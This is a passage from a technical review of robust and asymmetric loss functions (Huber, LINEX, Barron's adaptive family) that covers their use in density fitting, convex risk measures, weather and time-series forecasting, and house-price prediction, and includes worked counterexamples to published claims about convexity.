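| Raw pixels | 8,662 | 9,602 | 10,177 | 10,240 |
| Cosine transform | 31,837 | 31,295 | 32,804 | 32,806 |
| Wavelets | 31,505 | 35,779 | 36,373 | 36,316 |

Both adaptive densities beat both fixed ones in every row. They perform almost equally well, with Student's t, a much older family whose tails also adjust, ahead on wavelets. The benefit therefore seems to come more from letting the tails adapt than from Barron's particular formula. Within one image, the fitted shapes ranged from close to normal around the eyes and mouth to close to Cauchy in the background and on flat areas of skin.

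In the second experiment, a network learned to estimate depth from single photographs taken from a moving car. Its average error fell from 0.398 to 0.332 with an adaptive α. With α fixed at 1, which only smooths the original method's absolute error, it fell to 0.356. Well over half the gain therefore came from the other changes, chiefly applying the loss to wavelets instead of pixels.

Barron replaced the Geman–McClure loss in an existing clustering method with his own and reported results for the best α on each of nine data sets. These results closed between 0.2% and 32% of the remaining gap to a perfect clustering. Because α = −2 reproduces the original method, choosing the best α after seeing the results could hardly have produced a worse score than the original.

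These experiments date from 2017 to 2019, and Barron says they were not meant to set records even then. They test whether a loss helps to train a model or fit a density, not whether it ranks competing point forecasts well.

### Later versions and uses

In *Adaptive Robust Kernels for Non-Linear Least Squares Problems* (2021), Chebrolu, Läbe and colleagues wanted to use negative values of α in robotics, where a large share of the data can be wrong. They made Z(α) finite by integrating only from −τ to τ, with τ equal to ten times the scale. With c fixed in advance, their algorithm alternates between choosing α from a grid that runs from −10 to 2 and re-estimating the remaining parameters.

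The cut-off τ affects the answer because, as τ grows, the integral for a negative α grows without limit, and so does the penalty for choosing that α. If errors beyond τ can occur, the total probability also exceeds 1, so the result is not a log-density. That may be harmless when aligning two laser scans, but it means the method is not a proper score for probability forecasts.

They tested it on eleven recorded car journeys by estimating how far the car had moved. The average position error was 2.03% of the distance travelled, against 2.35% for Barron's version and 6.34% for a fixed Huber loss. Each difference comes mostly from a single journey. The Huber estimate had an error of 49% on one journey and averaged 2.1% on the other ten, about the same as the new method. Adapting α helped here mainly by avoiding a large failure, which may well matter more in a robot than a small gain on every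 trip.

Deniz, Sánchez and colleagues (2026), in *Outlier-Robust Nonlinear Moving Horizon Estimation using Adaptive Loss Functions*, track a simulated tractor and trailer whose satellite position readings are sometimes badly wrong. They use the square of Barron's ψ as the loss, keep α between 1 and 2, and replace log Z(α) with a penalty γ(2 − α)². The penalty is easier to compute and always pulls α back towards 2, which gives squared error, when the data are clean. But the user must choose γ, so the method replaces one tuning parameter with another. The convexity threshold at α = 1 also no longer applies. For large errors the new loss grows like |e|^(2α − 2), so its slope decreases whenever α is below about 1.5.

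*Adaptive Robust Estimator for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* uses Barron's family to average the rewards that language models receive during training, which can include extreme values. Li and colleagues fit both α and c by likelihood. When α is below 1, the equation for the average can have several solutions, so their theory uses the one near a preliminary estimate. They prove that if the variance is finite, α is between 0 and 1, and c grows faster than the square root of the sample size, the estimate converges to the true mean and is as precise as the sample mean in large samples. Letting Huber's threshold grow with the sample size can remove bias in a similar way.

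Six months later, several of the same researchers chose a convex member of Barron's family. In *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) fix α at 1 because the solution is then unique. They state that for skewed rewards this solution is a robust reference value, not the mean.

*An End-to-end Building Load Forecasting Framework with Patch-based Information Fusion Network* (2026) uses related losses to forecast buildings' electricity demand. It trains its model on a blend of a Geman–McClure-type loss and a logarithmic one, with weights that depend on the spread of the current errors, to stop sudden spikes from destabilising training. But spikes in demand are often real, and a loss that discounts them trains the model to forecast as if they were faults in the data. Because the blend changes during training,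 no single functional describes the target of the finished forecast.

Barron has since rebuilt the family on a simpler idea. Barron (2025), in *A Power Transform*, starts from half the squared error, y = (e/c)²/2, and bends it with a function that has one parameter λ. For negative λ other than −1 the loss is

L = −(λ/(λ + 1)) · [(1 − y/λ)^(λ + 1) − 1],

which is the 2017 formula with λ = α/2 − 1. Squared error is now at λ = 0, pseudo-Huber at −1/2, Cauchy at −1 and Geman–McClure at −2. The density still doesn't exist below λ = −1, the same limit as α = 0.

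The new members, which have λ above 1, are the opposite of robust. Their loss becomes infinite at a finite error, which is √2 times c in the extreme case. A forecaster scored this way would have to choose a forecast within that distance of every possible outcome, so the rarest outcomes would determine the forecast.

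## 2022 to 2025: the three losses tested for convex risk

Righi, Müller and Moresco (2022), in *A risk measurement approach from risk-averse stochastic optimization of score functions*, put Huber's loss, LINEX and Barron's family into one framework for measuring financial risk. They treat the optimal forecast as a measure of risk and the smallest achievable loss as a measure of spread. Apart from squared error, which gives the mean, only LINEX with *a* > 0 produces a convex risk measure. In the May 2023 revision of their preprint, they reach a different conclusion about Huber's loss. The journal version, Righi, Müller and Moresco (2025), has the same title, but the claims disputed below come from the preprint.

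### The framework

The framework accepts any convex loss that depends only on the error and is zero only when the error is zero. The new element is that a coherent risk measure ρ replaces the expectation. A coherent risk measure is the highest expected value over some set of probability distributions, so the forecaster minimises the expected loss under whichever distribution in the set makes it highest. Righi and colleagues require the set to include the forecaster's own distribution. If it contains nothing else, ρ is the ordinary expectation. They then define

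R(Y) = the x that minimises ρ(L(Y − x)),

D(Y) = the smallest value of ρ(L(Y − x)).

R is the risk and D is the deviation. The preprint treats outcomes as gains, so the signs are converted here. If several forecasts tie, R is the highest of them, the cautious choice.

In this example, the score is squared error and the five equally likely losses are 0, 1, 2, 5 and 22. If ρ is the ordinary expectation, R is the mean, 6. If ρ is Expected Shortfall over the worst 60% of cases, the forecaster minimises the average of the three largest squared errors, and R rises to 7.67. If ρ is the maximum, the forecaster minimises the largest squared error, and R is 11, halfway between 0 and 22.

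A stricter ρ guards against large forecast errors rather than large losses, so it does not always give a more cautious capital requirement. Suppose the five outcomes are gains instead, so the losses are 0, −1, −2, −5 and −22. The mean is −6, and the forecast that minimises the largest error is −11. The stricter ρ makes the position look safer because the large error it guards against is an unexpected gain.

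A strict ρ can also remove the robustness of the loss inside it. When only the largest error counts, every symmetric loss that grows with the size of the error gives the midpoint of the outcomes' range as the forecast. Under Huber loss with k = 2, the forecast is then 11 instead of 2.5, and it moves to 51 when the last outcome changes from 22 to 102.

### LINEX passes, but the stated condition has the wrong sign

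Under the ordinary expectation, the optimal LINEX forecast is the entropic risk measure, which is convex for every positive a. Righi and colleagues reach this correct conclusion from an incorrect condition. They write the loss as a function f of the gain minus its forecast, and they require the derivative f′ to be convex. Switching from gains to losses reverses the sign of the error, so

L(e) = f(−e) and ψ(e) = −f′(−e).

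The graph of ψ is therefore the graph of f′ reflected left to right and then flipped upside down. The reflection leaves a convex curve convex, but the flip makes a convex curve concave and a concave curve convex. The optimal forecast is a convex risk measure when ψ is convex, so the requirement should be that f′ is *concave*.

For LINEX, f(u) = exp(−au) + au − 1, and f′(u) = a − a·exp(−au). This derivative is concave when a is positive, but Righi and colleagues describe it as convex. Their proof also puts R(X) into the condition for an optimum where −R(X) belongs, and the two mistakes cancel.

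The mistakes don't cancel for expectiles. With gains and α = 0.8, f′ is convex and meets the stated condition, but the resulting risk measure is the 0.2-expectile of the loss, which rose from 0.33 to 0.5 under diversification in the earlier three-scenario example. Righi and colleagues give the correct range for gains, α ≤ 0.5, when they discuss expectiles separately.

### Huber's loss fails

Huber's loss still fails the condition for a convex risk measure after the sign is corrected. Its derivative ψ rises between the two thresholds and is constant beyond them, so it is neither convex nor concave, and it isn't strictly increasing. Righi and colleagues nevertheless state that the derivative is convex and strictly increasing, and conclude that Huber loss gives a convex risk measure.

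The theorem of Bellini and colleagues assumes a strictly convex loss, which Huber's is not, so a separate counterexample is useful. Let k = 1 and consider two positions that differ only in which scenario brings the loss of 2:

| Scenario | Probability | Loss Y | Loss Z | Half of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| B | 1/4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 1/4 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

For Y, the forecast −1/3 leaves errors of −2/3, 1/3 and 7/3. Clipping reduces the last one to 1, and the average is

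(1/2)(−2/3) + (1/4)(1/3) + (1/4)(1) = 0.

So −1/3 is the optimal forecast for Y and for Z, which has the same distribution. The blend's loss is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and its optimal forecast is 0. A convex risk measure could assign the blend at most −1/3.

Y, Z and the blend all have a mean loss of zero. The Huber mean is lower for Y and Z than for the blend because it counts only part of their loss of 2. Blending splits that loss into a loss of 1 in each of two scenarios, which is small enough to count in full. A higher threshold doesn't help, because multiplying every outcome in the table by k produces the same failure at threshold k.

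If only the low outcomes are clipped, the optimal forecast is a convex risk measure. In this case ψ(e) = e for errors above −k and ψ(e) = −k below that, which is convex. With k = 2, the forecast in the running example is 14, because the pull of 22 − 14 = 8 from the largest loss balances four pulls of 2 from the others. The modified loss protects against a mistyped gain but not against a mistyped loss. If the last outcome is changed to 102, the forecast rises to 94.

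### Every symmetric loss except squared error fails

Among symmetric losses, the condition on ψ leaves only squared error. Another argument reaches the same result without ψ. Suppose L(−e) = L(e), and let T(Y) be the optimal forecast, assumed for now to be unique. The error from forecasting −x for −Y is −(Y − x), which has the same loss as Y − x. The best forecast for −Y is therefore the negative of the best forecast for Y:

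T(−Y) = −T(Y).

Debrauwer and colleagues prove this property for a wider class of functionals and list Huber loss among the symmetric losses.

Now suppose T satisfies the convexity axiom. For two positions Y and Z and a weight λ between 0 and 1,

T(λY + (1 − λ)Z) ≤ λT(Y) + (1 − λ)T(Z).

The axiom must also hold for −Y and −Z. Replacing T(−Y) with −T(Y), and likewise for the others, gives

−T(λY + (1 − λ)Z) ≤ −λT(Y) − (1 − λ)T(Z),

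which is the same inequality in the opposite direction. Both can hold only if the two sides are equal, so the forecast for a blend must be exactly the blend of the forecasts. In other words, T must be linear.

A linear forecast that depends only on the distribution of the loss has to be the mean. For example, a position might lose 0, 1, 2, 5 and 22 in five equally likely scenarios. Rotating these losses by one, two, three or four scenarios gives four more positions with the same distribution, and therefore the same forecast. An investor who holds a fifth of each of the five positions loses exactly 6 in every scenario, and the best forecast of a sure loss of 6 is 6. Because the forecast is linear, this 6 is the average of the five equal forecasts, so each of them must also be 6, which is the mean of the original losses.

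The same rotation gives a quick test when T is only convex, because the forecast for the sure loss can't exceed the average forecast for the five positions. A convex risk measure that depends only on the distribution therefore never falls below the mean. The Huber mean of 2.5 in the running example fails this test, because five positions rated at 2.5 each average to a certain loss of 6.

Righi and colleagues include Barron's family in their framework for α ≥ 1 but don't claim that the resulting risk measure is convex. Because the family is symmetric, only α = 2 passes the test for convex risk. At α = 1 and α = 0, the forecasts in the running example are below the mean, so both fail the rotation test. That test doesn't require a unique forecast for every distribution, so it also works for the non-convex members, which can have several forecasts for the same distribution.

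Values of α above 2 also fail, although they give large errors more weight. At α = 4, the forecast for the five losses is 9.44, well above their mean of 6. If the five outcomes are gains instead, the forecast is −9.44, below the mean loss of −6.

Failing the convexity axiom may not matter to someone who isn't setting capital. *Flexible risk design using bi-directional dispersion* (2022) proposes optimal forecasts of this general kind as objectives for training machine-learning models. The aim there is to control how strongly unusually high and low training losses affect the result, and a symmetric ψ that levels off can be sensible for that.

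### Replacing the expectation breaks more

Righi and colleagues state that squared error gives a convex risk measure for *every* coherent ρ, not only for the ordinary expectation. Take three equally likely scenarios and a position that gains 1 in one of them and nothing in the others, so its losses are (−1, 0, 0). Let the other position have losses (0, −1, 0), and let ρ be Expected Shortfall over the worst third of cases. With three scenarios, that is simply the largest squared error. The best forecast is the centre of the range:

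- −1/2 for either position alone
- −1/4 for half of each, with losses (−1/2, −1/2, 0)

The blend gets the higher risk, so convexity fails. The theorem requires ρ(L(Y − x)) to have a strictly increasing derivative in x, but in the example this is checked only for squared error itself. Here the largest squared error has a kink at the best forecast.

A much milder ρ also fails. One of the preprint's examples is the mean plus β times the semi-deviation, which measures spread above the mean when applied to losses. With β = 0.25, the forecast is about −0.43 for each position and −0.29 for the blend.

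LINEX has the same problem. When only the largest LINEX loss counts, the forecast for a position whose losses range from l to h is

x = (1/a) log[(exp(ah) − exp(al))/(a(h − l))].

For a = 0.5, this gives −0.48 for each position and −0.24 for the blend. So LINEX produces a convex risk measure under the ordinary expectation, but not under every coherent ρ.

The proof for the ordinary expectation uses a single probability distribution, under which the errors of Y and Z, each measured from its own best forecast, both have an average ψ of zero. But ρ uses the worst distribution for each position separately, and the distribution that is worst for the blend may be worst for neither Y nor Z. The average ψ of their errors under that distribution therefore need not be zero.

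Even monotonicity can fail for this reason. Suppose scenarios A, B and C have probabilities of 45%, 5% and 50%, and the position loses 0, 4 and 4 in them. Let ρ be the larger of two expectations, one with weights of 90% on A and 10% on B, the other with all its weight on C. This ρ is coherent, and its set of distributions includes the forecaster's, which is the average of these two. The best forecast under squared error is 2, where the expected squared error is 4 under both sets of weights.

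If the loss in B rises from 4 to 5, the best forecast falls to 1.93. The larger loss raises the expected squared error under the weights on A and B, and the forecaster can reduce that error only by moving closer to the 0 in scenario A, which carries most of the weight. The position is now worse in one scenario and better in none, yet its measured risk is lower. Righi and colleagues state that R is always monotone, but their proof doesn't account for the change in the worst distribution when the position changes.

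A convex loss rules this out under the ordinary expectation. *Two-Regime Risk Summaries under Convex Loss* (Nistor and Popescu, 2026) describes another breakdown caused by an added optimisation. Its summary splits losses into a moderate and a severe group and reports a level for each, with the split and the levels chosen together to minimise the expected loss. Under squared error, three equally likely losses of 0, 1 and 3 give levels of 0.5 and 3. If the loss of 1 rises to 2, the best split changes and the levels become 0 and 2.5. Both levels fall although the losses have become worse, even though each level is a mean and neither would have fallen if the split had stayed fixed.

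A supervisor who wants caution about losses can build it into the distribution of the outcome instead. Debrauwer and colleagues reweight the outcomes by rank and minimise the expected squared error. The optimal forecast is the mean of the reweighted distribution, and it is a coherent risk measure if the weights never decrease towards the worst losses. In the running example, putting all the weight on the worst 40% of outcomes gives the Expected Shortfall, (5 + 22)/2 = 13.5. Applying the same Expected Shortfall to the squared errors, as in the framework of Righi and colleagues, gives 11. The reweighted loss isn't an ordinary score, though, because its weights depend on the outcome's whole distribution, so a judge can't compute them from one forecast and one outcome.

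### The deviation measure is convex for every convex loss

D, by contrast, satisfies the convexity axiom for every convex loss and every coherent ρ. The proof for the ordinary expectation still works, because it compares the losses scenario by scenario and a coherent ρ preserves that comparison.

In the Huber counterexample, D falls from 0.583 for Y or Z alone to 0.5 for the blend, although the forecast rises. In the squared-error example with the worst third of cases, D falls from 1/4 to 1/16.

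The guarantee for D requires a convex loss, so it doesn't cover Barron losses with α < 1. Suppose there are ten equally likely scenarios and two positions, each of which loses 10 in a different scenario and nothing in the others. Under Cauchy loss (α = 0, c = 1), D is 0.39 for either position alone and 0.52 for a portfolio with half of each. The loss grows so slowly for large errors that two errors of about 5 give a larger total loss than one of about 10.

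Righi and colleagues use D to choose portfolios, and show that a regression finds the one with the smallest deviation. The idea is easiest to see with two assets. Fit the loss of one asset, Y₁, by μ + b(Y₁ − Y₂). The residual is

Y₁ − b(Y₁ − Y₂) − μ = (1 − b)Y₁ + bY₂ − μ,

which is the error from forecasting μ for a portfolio with weights 1 − b and b. Minimising the regression loss therefore chooses the weights and the forecast together. This works for Huber loss as well as squared error, and it doesn't depend on the mistaken claim about R.

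The abstract of the journal version describes D as a "generalized deviation measure". The preprint uses that term more strictly, requiring D to double when every outcome doubles. Absolute error meets this requirement, but the three families with fixed parameters don't. For Huber loss with k = 2, doubling the outcomes in the running example raises D from 8.85 to 19.2.

D isn't a capital requirement, because adding a sure loss to a position leaves it unchanged. Adding the mean repairs this. Han, Liu and Yu (2025), in *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning Based on Convex Scoring Functions*, include objectives of the form

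E[Y] + λD(Y)

among those they use to train automated decision-makers, with trading as an application. They note that their risk objectives need not satisfy monotonicity or translation. With variance as D, for example, the sum can break monotonicity. A free ticket with a 1% chance of winning 1,000 has a mean loss of −10 and a variance of 9,900, so with λ = 1 its risk is 9,890. Having no ticket has a risk of zero.

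Huber loss can produce a convex risk measure through its smallest expected loss, D(Y), though not through its optimal forecast. Its ψ never falls below −k, so for any fixed forecast x, Y + λL(Y − x) never decreases as Y rises, provided λ is at most 1/k. E[Y] + D(Y)/k is therefore monotone, and since it also satisfies translation and convexity, it is a convex risk measure. With k = 2, the free ticket has a risk of −0.01, slightly better than the 0 for holding nothing, and the risk in the running example is 6 + 8.85/2, or about 10.4.

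The same construction links quantities from earlier sections. Under absolute error, the mean plus D is 6 + 5.2 = 11.2, the average of the worst half of the outcomes. For LINEX with a positive a, the mean plus D/a is the entropic risk measure. (Righi and colleagues omit the factor a from the LINEX deviation, which doesn't affect its convexity.) But adding the mean makes the result sensitive to outliers again. When the last outcome changes to 102, the Huber version rises from 10.4 to 42.4.

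### The three families compared

An optimal forecast can be a convex risk measure only if the loss penalizes large errors heavily enough. A convex ψ makes the loss grow at least as fast as a quadratic when the outcome is above the forecast. In the running example, the mean is 6, so an outcome of 22 is an error of 16, and its loss must be at least 16 × 16 = 256 times the loss for an error of 1. For squared error, the ratio is exactly 256. A higher ratio isn't enough, because the loss must also meet the condition for outcomes below the forecast.

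The table compares the losses under the ordinary expectation. The relative cost is for an outcome above the forecast.

| Loss | Optimal forecast, last outcome 22 | Optimal forecast, last outcome 102 | Cost of an error of 16 relative to an error of 1 | Convex loss? | Convex risk measure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LINEX, a = 0.5 | 18.78 | 98.78 | about 20,000 | yes | yes |
| Squared error (Barron, α = 2) | 6 | 22 | 256 | yes | yes |
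| LINEX, a = −0.5 | 1.78 | 1.78 | 66 | yes | no |
| Huber, k = 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 60 | yes | no |
| Barron, α = 1, c = 1 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 36 | yes | no |
| Barron, α = 0, c = 1 | 1.41 | 1.35 | 12 | no | no |

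## 2022 to 2026: forecasts trained on one loss and scored on another

Forecasters who use machine learning usually train a model by minimising one loss on past data, and then they or others rank its forecasts with another. If the two losses have different optimal forecasts, even a model that gives the optimal forecast for the first loss will score worse on the second than it could, as Gneiting's statistician does under absolute error.

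Suppose the outcome is lognormal and its logarithm has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The outcome's median is then 1 and its mean is 1.65. A model trained on absolute error that learns this distribution perfectly forecasts the median, so its expected squared error is (1.65 − 1)², or 0.42, above the minimum. This excess is 9% of the outcome's variance, and more data can't reduce it because it comes entirely from the choice of training loss.

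| Forecast | Expected squared error | Expected absolute error | Expected Huber loss, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (median) | 5.09 | **1.126** | 0.762 |
| 1.15 (Huber mean, k = 1) | 4.92 | 1.134 | **0.754** |
| 1.65 (mean) | **4.67** | 1.263 | 0.838 |

The mismatch works in the other direction too. A perfect model trained on squared error has an expected absolute error 12% above the minimum.

When data are scarce, training on a robust loss can improve a squared-error score even though it estimates something other than the mean, just as a low Huber threshold can help in a small sample. For example, with fewer than about nine observations of this lognormal outcome, the sample median has a smaller expected squared distance from the true mean than the sample mean does.

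An experimenter can separate the two effects by training the same model on each loss and scoring both versions on both losses. If each version scores better on the loss it was trained on, the gain comes from matching the forecast's target to the score. If one version scores better on both, its loss probably improves the training itself. Scoring both versions on only one loss can still be informative. If a model trained on Huber loss has lower squared error than the same model trained on squared error, a better-matched target can't explain the improvement.

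### Weather models

*FuXi* (2023) describes a machine-learned model that forecasts global weather up to 15 days ahead. The model is trained on latitude-weighted absolute error, but weather researchers usually rank such models by squared error. For many variables this difference probably matters little, because the errors are roughly symmetric and the mean is close to the median. Wang, Li and Wang (2026), in *TaiJi*, compared five forecasting systems over 2020 and found that FuXi was the strongest single system at medium range despite the mismatch.

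*Data-driven ensemble prediction of the global ocean* (2026) describes a later FuXi model trained mainly on Charbonnier loss, √(e² + ε²). Barron built the 2017 family from a generalised version of this loss. The ocean model sets ε to a small constant for numerical stability, so its loss is absolute error slightly rounded at zero, and the model still learns to forecast a value near the median.

*VeinCast* (2026), by contrast, trains a weather model on Huber loss with a threshold of 2 after rescaling each variable. If the rescaling gives each variable a standard deviation of 1, only errors larger than two standard deviations fall in the linear part of the loss. Short-range forecasts rarely have errors that large, so the loss is nearly squared error and the target is nearly the mean. The two models have different targets because their thresholds differ so much relative to their errors.

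Training on absolute error is a serious problem for rain forecasts because it favors the median, which is zero when the chance of rain is 40%. Wang and colleagues trained a small network on absolute error to combine the five systems. They tested it on falls of at least 30 mm in six hours, which make up 0.06% of the cases and 3.1% of all precipitation. The network predicted such falls too rarely, and this bias grew at longer range.

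Their score for heavy rain is the critical success index (CSI), which is hits divided by the sum of hits, misses and false alarms. Predicting heavy rain where its probability is p adds p expected hits to the numerator and 1 − p expected false alarms to the denominator. (Heavy rain that occurs is in the denominator either way, as a hit or a miss.) The index therefore rises if p/(1 − p) is larger than its current value. At a CSI of 0.25, predicting heavy rain raises the index whenever the probability exceeds 20%, but a median forecast predicts it only above 50%.

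Wang and colleagues then trained the network further on a smooth version of the CSI, plus a penalty for predicting heavy rain more or less often than it occurs. At lead times of 24 hours or more, the CSI rose markedly, and the predicted frequency of heavy rain stayed close to the observed frequency. The improvement came from training on a loss that matched the score. A robust loss would have worked against this improvement, because the CSI counts the rare large values.

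Matching also explains a result for ensembles, which are sets of forecasts that represent the uncertainty. *FuXi-ENS* (2024) reports that a 48-member ensemble did better when it trained on the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) than when the same model trained on absolute error. For an outcome y, and two independent draws X and X′ from the forecast distribution, the CRPS is

E|X − y| − ½E|X − X′|.

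The first term is the average absolute error of the members. The second lowers the penalty when the members differ from one another. With absolute error alone, every member's expected loss is lowest at the median, so the loss does not reward representing uncertainty.

Fudan University and SAIS's *FuXi-2.1* has about the same squared error as the original FuXi but detects extremes better. The CSI rose from 0.014 to 0.024 for rain of at least 100 mm, and from 0 to 0.044 for winds of at least 28.5 metres per second, which the original never predicted. It is unclear what caused the improvement, because the developers changed several parts of the architecture at once and don't name the training loss. The figures also come from a limited set of sample cases.

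*Learning to Advect* (2026) introduces a weather model called PARADIS and trains it on a *reversed* Huber loss, which is linear for small errors and quadratic for large ones. It also trains a model with the same architecture and training set-up on squared error. Puzzlingly, the reversed Huber version did as well or better on squared error over ten days for every variable shown, even though the other model was trained on that loss. The clearest gain was in temperature near the ground after about four days, while humidity hardly changed.

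A better-matched target can't explain this, since the twin was trained on the score itself. Robustness can't either, because reversed Huber loss is sensitive to outliers. In a simple version, the slope has size 2 for errors smaller than 2 and equals the error beyond that. For the five equally likely outcomes 0, 1, 2, 5 and 22, the optimal forecast is 5.75, close to the mean of 6. If the last outcome is 102 instead, the optimal forecast is 22, exactly the mean. The benefit may come from the steeper slope for small errors during training, which could matter when a model repeatedly uses its own forecasts as input over ten days. But with only one model for each loss, part of the difference could also be chance.

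Squared error may be the wrong score for these models. In 2020, PARADIS and FuXi had similar errors in the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface at five days (272 and 280 in the usual units), but at ten days FuXi's error was much lower (634 against 748). *Learning to Advect* also reports that FuXi's forecasts become much smoother than real weather after about day five. Smoothing lowers squared error because the average of many possible weather maps is smooth, but it also removes the small-scale detail that someone watching for storms needs.

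### General time-series models

Large models that forecast any kind of time series often train on Huber loss. *Time-MoE* (2024) presents a family of models with up to 2.4 billion parameters and uses the loss to keep training stable. When forecasting 96 steps ahead, its smallest model had an average squared error of 0.262 over six data sets, compared with 0.267 when it was trained on squared error. Squared error was also the score, so the 2% gain can't come from Huber loss matching the score better, which suggests that it came from more stable training.

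This small difference has been influential. *Seg-MoE* (2026) adopts Huber loss and cites the earlier work for the claim that this loss gives better forecasts than squared or absolute error. *MoHETS* (2026) also adopts it, on the grounds that spikes in the data can otherwise destabilise a model made of many specialised parts.

*Investigating Compositional Reasoning in Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) reports twelve error figures, each with a spread, for a model trained with several losses. Training with Huber loss gives a lower error than training with squared error in eight of the twelve. However, in eleven of the twelve the difference is smaller than the larger of the two spreads, and the remaining one favours squared error. These results show no clear difference between the two losses.

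*This Time is Different* (2025) introduces Toto, a model that uses Barron's loss in training and forecasts measurements from computer systems, such as the number of failed requests. These series have many extreme values, and are often flat for long periods before they spike. Toto predicts a whole distribution. Its training loss gives 57% of the weight to the distribution's logarithmic score and 43% to Barron's loss for the distribution's mean, with α = 0 (Cauchy loss) and a scale of 0.1, which the developers chose by trying different settings.

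For skewed data, different forecasts minimize these losses. The logarithmic score is best when Toto predicts the true distribution, and therefore the true mean. Cauchy loss with a small scale pulls the predicted mean towards the densest cluster of outcomes. One of the final scores, absolute error relative to that of a naive forecast, is lowest when the forecast is the median.

Toto nevertheless had the lowest relative absolute error on a new benchmark of 2,807 sets of such series, at 0.617 against 0.710 for the next best model. It is unclear how much of this lead comes from the loss, because Toto also has a different architecture and 43% of its training data came from Datadog's monitoring systems. Datadog also supplied the benchmark, though from a separate environment. *This Time is Different* calls the combined loss critical for avoiding degenerate solutions in training, which is an argument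 that it makes training more robust, not that it gives the model a better target.

### House prices and company revenues

Varian proposed LINEX for assessing houses, and a recent study returns to that problem. Dixit, Holan and Wikle (2024), in *Incorporating Asymmetric Loss for Real Estate Prediction with Area-level Spatial Data*, model the typical value of a three-bedroom home in each of New Jersey's 21 counties. They take the seller's side, so an estimate that is too low costs more. They fit the model once and then compute different forecasts from the same distributions: the mean for squared error, and LINEX forecasts with a = 0.6 and a = 1.1, in units of $10,000. (They define the error as forecast minus outcome, so their parameters are negative.)

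Because the fitted model is the same throughout, the forecasts differ only because they target different losses. Each forecast is best under its own loss by construction, so the study measures how much expected loss increases when a forecast made for one loss is scored on another. Suppose the uncertainty about one county is normal with a standard deviation of about $34,500. The LINEX forecast with a = 0.6 is then at the 85th percentile, which is also its average position across the counties. The table gives the extra expected loss, relative to the optimal forecast, for this normal case.

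| True loss | Mean | LINEX forecast, a = 0.6 | LINEX forecast, a = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0% | 107% | 361% |
| LINEX, a = 0.6 | 252% | 0% | 45% |

If the true loss is LINEX, ignoring the asymmetry is much worse than exaggerating it. Dixit and colleagues find a similar pattern in the spread of the extra losses across counties. With LINEX at a = 0.6 as the true loss, forecasting the mean gives a gap between the upper and lower quartiles of 5.9 times the minimum loss, compared with 0.36 times for the forecast with a = 1.1. If the true loss is squared error, exaggerating the asymmetry is the worst mistake in the table.

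*Deep Huber quantile regression networks* avoids the mismatch by using the same asymmetric Huber loss for training and scoring. Its main test covers 8,843 house sales in Melbourne, and a smaller one uses 506 records from Boston. Both compare three network designs rather than different losses, so they don't show whether Huber training helps. The paper also supplies a useful check, which is the share of the total absolute clipped error that comes from outcomes below the forecast. This share should equal the target level, which is one half for a symmetric loss with equal thresholds. In the Boston test the target was 0.50, and the three networks reached 0.50, 0.26 and 0.40. The last two forecast too low and also had worse average scores, 7.38 and 5.79 against 3.99 for the first.

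The same paper objects to the common practice of training models on Huber loss and then comparing them on squared and absolute error, because the three losses generally have different optimal forecasts. The objection is too strict as a rule for training, because a robust loss can still give a better estimate of a mean than squared error does.

van Eijk and Ghosh (2025), in *Bayesian Modal Regression for Forecast Combinations*, combine analysts' forecasts of company revenue. They replace normal errors with skewed error distributions, one of which corresponds to LINEX. The version that did better than ordinary mean regression used a different one, the asymmetric Laplace distribution, which corresponds to tilted absolute error. Their two scores are the hit rate, which counts how often a forecast is on the right side of the analysts' consensus, and the win rate, which counts how often it beats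 the consensus.

Neither score rewards accuracy in the usual sense. Suppose revenue has a 60% chance of exceeding the consensus. A forecast just above the consensus will be closer than the consensus to the outcome almost 60% of the time. Raising the forecast further lowers this win rate, even if revenue is likely to be far higher. The new method changes the tails, the asymmetry and the target together, so it is unclear which of these changes explains its advantage.

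### Setting k, a, α and c

A parameter such as Huber's threshold k can be set in training to whatever value gives the best forecasts. But when the loss is used for scoring, the parameter defines which forecast is best, so data on past errors can't determine it unless someone also specifies how harmful different errors are.

Stated costs are the best basis for a score when they exist. The caps on Joe's profits and losses from ice cream determined the Huber thresholds, and *Deep Huber quantile regression networks* sets the thresholds the same way for a house investor. For LINEX, the judge can ask what size of miss, d, is twice as bad in one direction as in the other, and then set a to about 1/d. In the Federal Reserve example, d was one percentage point.

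When the costs of errors are unknown, an expert can choose a loss's parameter by comparing examples of errors, as the Bureau of Meteorology did before settling on 3°C. Under Cressie's rule for LINEX, *a* is instead set so that the forecast matches a given quantile. The required value of *a* depends on the uncertainty, so one value can't give the same quantile in every county.

Dixit and colleagues use a third method, which Jayasinghe and co-authors proposed in 2022. It combines the number and size of the errors in each direction into one figure, plots that figure against a, and selects the value of a where the curve bends. In New Jersey the curve had two bends, at 0.6 and 1.1. The corresponding forecasts are on average at the 85th and 99th percentiles, a large difference for a seller. The plot contains no information about costs, so it can't be used to choose between the two values.

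Likelihood has the same limitation. If we turn LINEX into a probability density for the error, as Barron did with the 2017 family, we get

p(e) = a·exp(ae − exp(ae)), for a > 0.

This is the reverse Gumbel distribution that van Eijk and Ghosh use. Its standard deviation is about 1.28/a. If the errors follow it and have a standard deviation of 2, fitting by likelihood gives a ≈ 0.64, regardless of how much harm the errors do. The fitted value describes which errors occur, and a business may have the opposite view of which ones do more harm. Barron's likelihood method for α and c likewise describes the tails of the errors, so it is a reasonable way to set a training loss but not a score.

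### Why validation needs a fixed score

Cross-validation trains a model with several settings on part of the data and compares the results on the rest. The comparison fails if we score each setting with its own loss, for the same reason that minimising Barron's loss over α fails. For any set of errors, the average LINEX loss shrinks to zero as a approaches zero, so Dixit and colleagues reject choosing a by minimising this average over a grid of values. Huber loss also shrinks to zero as k does. For the outcomes 0, 1, 2, 5 and 22, the smallest expected Huber loss falls from 8.85 at k = 2 to 4.8 at k = 1 and 0.52 at k = 0.1.

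The remedy is to judge all settings by one fixed score. If that score is squared error, cross-validation finds the k that gives the best estimates of the mean. Faulty validation data can still distort the choice, as the artificial spikes did in the temperature test by Taggart and colleagues.

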